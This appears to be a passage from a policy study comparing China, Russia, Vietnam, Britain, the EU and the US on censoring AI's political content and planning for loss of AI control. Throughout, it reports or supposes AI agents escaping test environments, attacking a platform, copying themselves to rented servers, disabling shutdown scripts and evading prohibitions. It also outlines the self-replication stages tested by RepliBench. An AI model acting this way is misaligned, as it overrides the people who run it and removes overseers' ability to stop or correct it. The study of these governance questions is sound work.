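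Commercial pressure explains more than political control does. In March 2025, Qianxin (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity company, complained in its magazine that AI developers were rushing out new versions and putting market share ahead of cybersecurity, while government bodies and businesses connected to the models without a security review. Qianxin sells security products, so it benefits from raising alarm, but the OpenClaw craze a year later fits its description. The Economist explains that Chinese companies usually give their models away, and that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance saw agents as a chance to make money by selling computing power. A company that charges for computing also earns more when an agent keeps running, so it has less incentive to perfect ways of stopping one.

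Political compliance costs money, since companies have to maintain thousands of test questions, and this fixed cost is a bigger burden for a start-up than for Alibaba. But someone hired to recognise a forbidden allusion to 1989 usually can't build a simulated company network and test whether an AI agent breaks out of it. The two jobs compete for money and managers' time more than for the same people, so each unit of effort spent on political compliance probably displaces much less than one unit of work on AI escaping control.

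The most convincing explanation is that officials check political content before launch and do not require a test for loss of control. Zhang and colleagues see the numerical pass marks in the content standard as a sign that regulators would be willing to set limits on dangerous capabilities too. Whether the lack of a required test for loss of control counts as crowding out depends on what officials would have required if they had not been busy with politics, which again raises the problem that L₀ cannot be observed.

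Some work on extreme risks has developed without being legally required. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that trigger extra precautions and "red lines" beyond which a developer should restrict further development or release, and it covers loss of control as well as biological and cyber threats. The same month, five more companies joined an updated version of the industry's voluntary safety commitments. In November 2025 the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk, based partly on how often people without expertise could produce complete attack code. All of this happened under the same political controls. Shanghai AI Laboratory has less need to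 sell products than DeepSeek or Moonshot does, which is again weak evidence that commercial pressure matters, though the laboratory may also have a lighter filing burden.

### Hidden accidents

The argument about information is older than the one about engineers. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, Drexel and Kelley (2023) argued that Beijing's willingness to take technological risks and its habit of mishandling crises make an AI disaster more likely in China. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) described how autocrats can mislead themselves by using AI. If officials use a model to gauge public opinion of driverless cars after censors have deleted the angry posts, they may conclude that people are content and expand the fleet. Censors then delete the new complaints too.

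For loss of control, the most valuable information is about near misses. Imagine ten laboratories whose agents share a flaw, each with a 5% chance per month of a small incident. If the laboratories share reports and fix the flaw at the end of the month in which the first incident occurs, they can expect

10 × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 1.25

incidents in all. If everyone keeps quiet, each laboratory has to learn from its own mistake, which makes ten. Now suppose one incident in twenty is irreversible. The chance of at least one irreversible incident is about 6% with sharing and 40% without it. (All these figures are invented.) The sharing doesn't have to be public, however. A regulator who heard about the first incident and quietly warned the other nine laboratories would achieve the same thing.

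So a lot depends on whether the regulator hears. A company has reason to report an incident if

r < q × c

where r is what it loses by reporting, c is what it loses if officials discover that it hid the incident, and q is the chance that they do. If reporting costs 10 million yuan, getting caught costs 40 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the company will keep quiet. At a 30% chance it will report. Political control affects this calculation in both directions. Censorship lowers q, because journalists and angry users are two of the ways in which officials find out what companies have hidden. On the other hand, the filing system raises q by giving officials access to products, and Singer and Sheehan note that an earlier registry taught CAC staff which information from AI companies was useful.

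Local media covered the Wuhan robotaxi stoppage of March 2026, according to The Economist, and senior officials were discussing such failures soon afterwards. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument, in which autocracies hide their accidents. The involvement of the Ministry of Public Security suggests that a body which protects the regime can also take notice of a machine failure with no political content.

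But it is very hard to hide more than a hundred cars stopped on a highway with passengers inside. An agent copying itself inside a company's data centre would be easier to hide because it wouldn't leave anyone stranded. The stoppage was also a fairly benign failure, because the cars stopped unnecessarily, while the worry about runaway AI is that it will keep going when it should stop. The stoppage shows that news of visible accidents can reach top leaders quickly, but whether other developers learned the cause matters more for prevention.

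Defenders of the Chinese system reply that Beijing acts fast once alarmed, and it has done so before. Officials restricted OpenClaw within weeks of the craze for it, and Singer and Sheehan describe how the government earlier crushed a tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Such a government could presumably shut down a dangerous AI project over its investors' objections.

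Speed helps less when the first serious failure is irreversible, and severity can discourage reporting. If an incident report is likely to lead to a ban on the product, r goes up and the next company has more reason to say nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers tries to address this by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

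Foreigners fill some of the gap. An American firm discovered that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British test environment, and the People's Daily took its example of models out of control from OpenAI's admission. Chinese developers can learn from both. Meng also drew a lesson more flattering to China, that engineers at the platform the OpenAI models attacked had to investigate with a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, because closed models' safeguards got in the way. State media can discuss an American accident more easily than a Chinese one, so this source of information is weakest on flaws that only Chinese models have.

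### Growth and rivalry as competitors

A push for growth could also crowd out work on loss of control. Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese policy swings between growth and control. Leaders, they argue, loosen the rules when they feel technologically vulnerable and tighten them when they feel strong. The table shows their periods, with official work on loss of control added.

| Period | Technology and economy | Rules on political content | Official work on loss of control |
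|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up; growth around 6.5% | Few | A general call for "controllable" AI |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident; growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes | Ethical norms with a right to stop AI |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shock of ChatGPT; growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Generative AI regulation, softer than its draft | First sentence and first framework |
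| Since early 2025 | Confident about AI, worried about the economy | National content standard, many more filings | Two more frameworks, guidelines on agents, a mandatory standard under way |

If censorship were the main thing crowding out work on loss of control, that work should be weakest when political rules are tightening. The second period fits this, but the fourth doesn't. If the pursuit of growth were the main obstacle, the work should be weakest when leaders are most anxious to catch up. The first period fits this, but the third doesn't, although the work that began then demanded little of anyone. Four periods can't settle the question, especially since the models became far more capable over the same years.

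When growth and censorship conflicted directly in 2023, the Party gave up some control over political content, which it guards more closely than almost anything else, so that Chinese companies could catch up. In April the CAC proposed a regulation that would have required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Singer and Sheehan report that scholars organised roundtables against the strictest provisions and that companies, notably Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final text in July was milder. No powerful regulator was pushing for rules against loss of control at the time, so a rule that slowed developers for that purpose would have had even less chance of being adopted.

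Rivalry with the United States has the same effect. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that China dismissed the American calls while warning that AI threatened its political, economic and social stability. Chinese officials may see such calls, like the export controls Chen complains about, as a way for the leading country to keep its lead. Xinhua likewise insists that making AI trustworthy doesn't mean putting it in shackles. Rivalry also affects which dangers officials see. Chen names two American models because of what others could do to China with them, and an official who thinks this way will worry less about what a Chinese model might do by itself.

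Chinese officials don't always put growth first. In December 2025, according to The Economist, Beijing's city government published a ruling that companies may not dismiss workers because AI has replaced them. This must cost some companies money, but officials will accept such costs when they fear unrest. The regime's insecurity can therefore lead it to restrain AI, but the restrictions target the kinds of public unrest that officials can already imagine.

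Two measures would help to separate the competing explanations. Delaying a powerful model until it passed a shutdown test would slow growth and perhaps help the Americans get ahead, but would not weaken the Party's political control. Publishing detailed accounts of AI accidents would have little effect on growth, but the Party would have to tolerate embarrassing news. The absence of a compulsory delay therefore points to growth and rivalry as the obstacles, while reluctance to publish accidents would point to political control. On current evidence, growth and rivalry do more than political control to limit funding and binding rules for work on AI escaping control, and political control hinders that work more by restricting information.

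The mandatory standard on agents should show whether officials will accept launch delays to reduce a danger unrelated to political content. They will have done so if the standard requires agents to pass a shutdown test before launch. If it covers only leaked data, misused permissions and forbidden output, the drafters will have passed up a chance to address loss of control, and it would be worth finding out whether the objections came from the censors or from the companies.

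## How other governments combine political control and concern about AI

Nobody can observe a China without the Communist Party, so other governments offer the next best evidence of how fear for a regime's survival affects work on preventing loss of control of AI. Authoritarian governments can be expected to plan for loss of control more than democracies do if fear for the regime leads to fear of losing control of AI, and less if political control crowds out such planning.

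The table below shows whether each of six governments controls political content in AI systems and whether it plans for loss of control. A government controls political content if it uses law or money to push AI systems toward or away from political views, so a ban on fraud or terrorist material doesn't count. It plans for loss of control if an official body requires, recommends or does something that would help if an AI system stopped following human direction. A speech alone doesn't count, because it takes little effort.

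| Government | Does it control AI's political content? | Does it officially plan for loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, as a condition of offering a chatbot to the public | Yes, mostly in guidance |
| Russia | Yes, through speech laws and support for models with "Russian values" | Not yet; Putin has called for limits on agents |
| Vietnam | Yes, mostly through general laws on speech | Partly; a binding law requires human control but describes no escape |
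| European Union | No | Yes; developers of the most capable models must assess the risk |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes; a government institute tests for it |
| United States | Partly, in federal purchases | Partly; a 2025 plan supports research on control, but the president plays down the danger |

### Russia: foreign values and cunning machines

Russia's government also suppresses organised opposition, but its AI developers are well behind the American and Chinese ones. On November 26, 2026, President Vladimir Putin expressed both political and technical worries about AI in a speech at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference run by Sber, the state-controlled bank that makes the chatbot GigaChat.

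Putin's stated political worry was that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of people and shapes their consciousness, according to Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026). He asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material so that developers can train models on Russian values. This proposal would change what the models learn from, whereas Chinese regulators tell companies which answers fail. Russian developers also have to obey speech laws that are older than their chatbots. One, in force since March 2022, punishes spreading "false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison. Even without a list of 31 risks like China's, companies can see that a frank answer about the war in Ukraine could get them into trouble.

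Putin also said that Russia must not end up in a position where somebody abroad presses a button and everything stops working. He was thinking of the foreign companies that had "simply left" and put their Russian customers in difficulty. Zhang Jun had spoken at the United Nations of a stop button as a protection for humanity, but the button Putin described is a threat because foreigners hold it. A Russian developer could meet Putin's demand by removing the foreign off switch without installing a domestic one, so "control" is as ambiguous in Russia as it is in China.

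Putin's technical worry was AI's autonomy, which he said had reached a qualitatively different level, according to RIA Novosti's *ИИ вышел на качественно иной уровень автономности* (2026). Models that only answered questions a couple of years ago now direct agents that plan their work, connect to other devices and correct their own mistakes. Balakirev's *Путин заявил о необходимости разграничений задач для ИИ и человека* (2026) reports that Putin wanted Russia to define which steps agents may not take without human control. Putin also warned that neural networks are becoming more cunning and try to get around some prohibitions.

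The remark about cunning is fairly good evidence that Putin or his speechwriters take disobedient AI seriously, since someone worried only about foreign software would have little reason to make it. But we can't infer much from it about why they do. Balakirev places the call for limits on agents right after a point about how AI might make and carry out business deals, which is a problem for commercial law. Rutkovskaya (2026), in *Путин: наблюдается рост инцидентов с использованием ИИ*, reports that Putin also spoke of a "black October" of AI-assisted cyberattacks. He said that AI multiplies people's mistakes and malice, and that its access to data and systems can create further threats. In these accounts he doesn't argue that runaway AI would endanger his own rule. He had led Russia for more than two decades by then, so the recent incidents explain the timing of his remarks better than a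 long-standing fear for his position does.

Eight weeks earlier, Putin had discussed a different danger at the Valdai Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum. According to Telyashev (2026), in *Путин вспомнил историю о советском ракетчике на фоне внедрения ИИ в ВПК*, Putin recalled Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov correctly doubted the report, but Putin said an ordinary algorithm would have treated it as grounds for a retaliatory strike.

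If an algorithm had ordered that strike, it would have followed its designers' instructions exactly. The danger is that people hand machines decisions they should make themselves. Uuk and colleagues describe a related category, "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI until they can no longer oversee them effectively. Wen Ping expressed a similar worry in the Chinese Party journal. Chinese diplomats also urge restraint with military AI. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and an arms race.

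Russia has yet to do most of what Putin proposes. In RT's *Путин: Россия должна сама контролировать безопасность отечественных ИИ-моделей* (2026), he says that Russia must set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its models, and proposes updating the national AI strategy to 2036. Rules on "behaviour" could require models to obey an order to stop, or to repeat the government's account of the war. He also wants AI to spread faster through the economy and warns against excessive restrictions. If the new strategy requires tests of whether agents obey, the answer to the second question will change to yes for Russia.

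### Vietnam: a binding rule on human control

Of the countries in the table, Vietnam has the political system most like China's, since a communist party rules there without legal opposition. It doesn't train frontier models, but it has a general AI law, which China still lacks. The legislature passed the law on December 10, 2025, and it took effect on March 1, 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law was a Party project, and Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam's first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025) quotes a statement that the country urgently needed it to "institutionalise the Politburo's resolutions", though the article presents the law's aims as innovation and national competitiveness.

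Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains relatively few political rules. It bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order, and it asks developers to respect Vietnamese cultural values. Its ban on using AI for anything that other laws prohibit matters more, because the penal code makes propaganda against the state a crime. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of state intervention in AI, or of attempts to build models that follow the government's politics, in Vietnam, Russia, Belarus, Iran and Thailand. But the Vietnamese AI law sets no minimum number of forbidden keywords and no pass rate for political answers. Companies classify their own systems by risk and report the riskier ones to the science ministry.

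The law is stricter about human control. Article 4 requires that people remain able to control and intervene in all decisions and behaviour of AI systems. Article 7 forbids anyone to obstruct, disable or falsify the mechanisms that make this possible. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them and step in, and requires operators to preserve that ability during use.

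Under Vietnam's law, the power company's runaway agent would probably count as high-risk because it could do significant damage. Its provider would have to show that the agent met the requirements before putting it into service. If the agent began disconnecting the wrong substations, the provider would have to fix, suspend or recall it urgently and inform the authorities, who could also ask for a suspension. These provisions are binding, whereas China's agent guidelines only recommend similar abilities. Companies still have time to comply, because the National Assembly of Vietnam gave systems already in operation 12 to 18 months.

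These provisions might not stop an agent that resists control. A recall doesn't remove a copy on a rented server, and the ban in Article 7 applies to people and organisations, so an agent that disabled its own shutdown script wouldn't break the law, though its provider might be liable for bad design. The articles on high-risk systems don't mention deception, self-copying or tests of whether a model obeys. The drafters may have been thinking of a hospital or school that relies too heavily on automated decisions. Because of these gaps, the table entry is "partly".

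Vietnam's ruling party fears for its position and has made human control of AI a legal duty, but this may not be evidence of carry-over. Vietnamese drafters seem to have borrowed the framework from the European Union's democracies, and the requirement for human control may have come with it. The Vietnamese law defines an AI system in nearly the same way as the EU does, including the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", and the EU's 2024 AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

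Vietnam's law exempts AI used only for defence, security or cryptography. A regime that feared runaway AI as a threat to its rule would have reason to worry most about the systems its army and police use. The exemption therefore suggests that Vietnam's concern with political control has not carried over into fear of losing control of AI. But this is only weak evidence, because the EU also exempts military and national security systems, and Vietnam may have secret rules for its own.

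### Britain and the EU: planning without a political test

The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, before TC260 first mentioned self-copying AI. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. British law forbids some content, such as terrorist material, but officials do not test chatbots before launch for what they say about the prime minister.

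The institute does test for abilities that could lead to loss of control. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for four parts of self-replication: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's parameters off a server, setting up the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running. The power company's agent took similar steps. Models at the time could rent cloud servers and copy parameters past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running for long. RepliBench gave testers a way to measure self-copying, which TC260 had only named as a danger.

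Britain's approach is also limited, because the institute has relied on developers to give it access voluntarily. Vietnam has a legal duty but no public record of testing agents comparable to Britain's. A country needs both testing and a legal duty if it wants to detect a dangerous model and keep it off the market, so the two countries have very different weaknesses that the table doesn't show.

The European Union has gone further in law. Its code of practice for makers of general-purpose models names four systemic risks, and Uuk and colleagues note that loss of control is one of them. Developers who follow the code must assess each risk and take steps to reduce it. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires companies to deal with systemic risks, and signing is one way to show that they comply. Neither the code nor the Act requires a model to support a particular ideology or party.

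Britain and the EU both plan for the possibility of losing control of AI, though neither has a ruling party with a permanent hold on power to protect. Such planning therefore does not require fear for a regime's survival.

### Purchasing conditions in the United States

President Donald Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" in July 2025. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. If a company breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

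These rules set conditions for federal purchases, while China's work as a licence to operate. An American developer whose chatbot defends racial quotas in hiring might lose federal contracts but could still sell it to everyone else. In China, a developer can't lawfully offer the public a chatbot that defends Tibetan independence. An American law controlling what every chatbot says about politics would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government, though the government has more freedom when it chooses what to buy.

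Purchasing conditions can still affect the public. Maintaining two versions of a model costs money, so a company might give everyone the one it built for federal agencies. Ball and Hackemann discuss China's content rules together with the Trump administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about DEI. The comparison is reasonable if the question is whether governments try to influence what models say, but a Chinese developer has much more to lose by refusing to comply.

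The American record on loss of control is mixed. On the day Trump signed the order, his administration also published an AI plan that called for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports that he was dismissive in September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for slower development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen", though he accepted a need for some regulation.

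Trump gave competition with China as his reason, saying "whoever wins AI wins." He didn't suggest that checking models for political bias left too little time to check whether they obey, and the order on "woke AI" requires far less of developers than the Chinese filing process. The American case therefore gives little support to the idea that political checks crowd out work on keeping AI under control. It does add to the evidence that rivalry discourages restraint in much the same way in democracies and dictatorships, since Putin also wants faster adoption and Chinese officials fear falling behind.

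### What each combination contradicts

| | Plans for loss of control | Does not plan for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls political content** | China and, in part, Vietnam: contradict the rule that political control prevents such planning | Russia so far: contradicts the rule that political control always leads to such planning |
| **Does not control political content** | Britain and the EU: contradict the rule that only fear for a regime leads to such planning | None of the six |

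The United States belongs partly in every cell, so it contradicts none of these rules clearly.

China is the strongest counterexample to the idea that political control simply crowds out concern about losing control of AI. It has the most elaborate political controls of the countries compared, and its officials have also written three frameworks that discuss loss of control. Vietnam has a binding duty, though it wasn't written with escaping AI in mind. However, China might plan even more for loss of control if it had no chatbots to censor, and comparing it with Britain can't show whether it would.

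Russia is a weaker case against carry-over, because its place in the table depends on what counts as planning. If Putin's speech counts, Russia belongs in the same cell as China. A defender of carry-over could also argue that Russian models are still too weak to frighten anyone in power, and that the fear will grow as they improve. That is plausible, but it limits the hypothesis to authoritarian states with very capable AI. China is the only such state in the table, so the other five no longer provide a test.

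### Why six governments can't measure an effect

A single counterexample can refute a rule about all governments, but to measure how much regime type matters one needs many comparable cases. Suppose that exactly three of the six governments planned for loss of control, and that they were the three authoritarian ones. That would look like impressive support for carry-over. But there are

6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

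ways to choose three governments from six, so chance alone would produce this perfect pattern one time in 20. The real pattern is much less tidy.

The six cases are also not independent. Vietnam appears to have borrowed from the EU, and both China and Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration. Officials in different countries have read about the same escaped AI agents. If one government's warning prompts another's, counting them separately overstates the evidence.

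The effect of regime type is also hard to separate from the effects of wealth and technical ability. The three democracies are rich and can pay for expert testers, while Vietnam and Russia are poorer and train weaker models. If Russia does less testing than Britain, the cause could be autocracy, a lack of money or a lack of models that seem dangerous enough to test.

Changes within one country avoid some of these problems. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models, including those that might evade human control by deception. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A new president with different priorities can explain the reversal, but regime type and wealth cannot, because the United States was a rich democracy with the world's leading AI companies on both dates.

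Studying a rich autocracy other than China would especially help separate the effects of regime type from those of wealth. The United Arab Emirates fits, since it bans political parties and has trained its own Falcon models. India could serve as a poorer democracy with its own AI developers. If Emirati officials required shutdown tests and defended them as protection for the ruling families, that would support carry-over more strongly than any evidence from Russia or Vietnam does.
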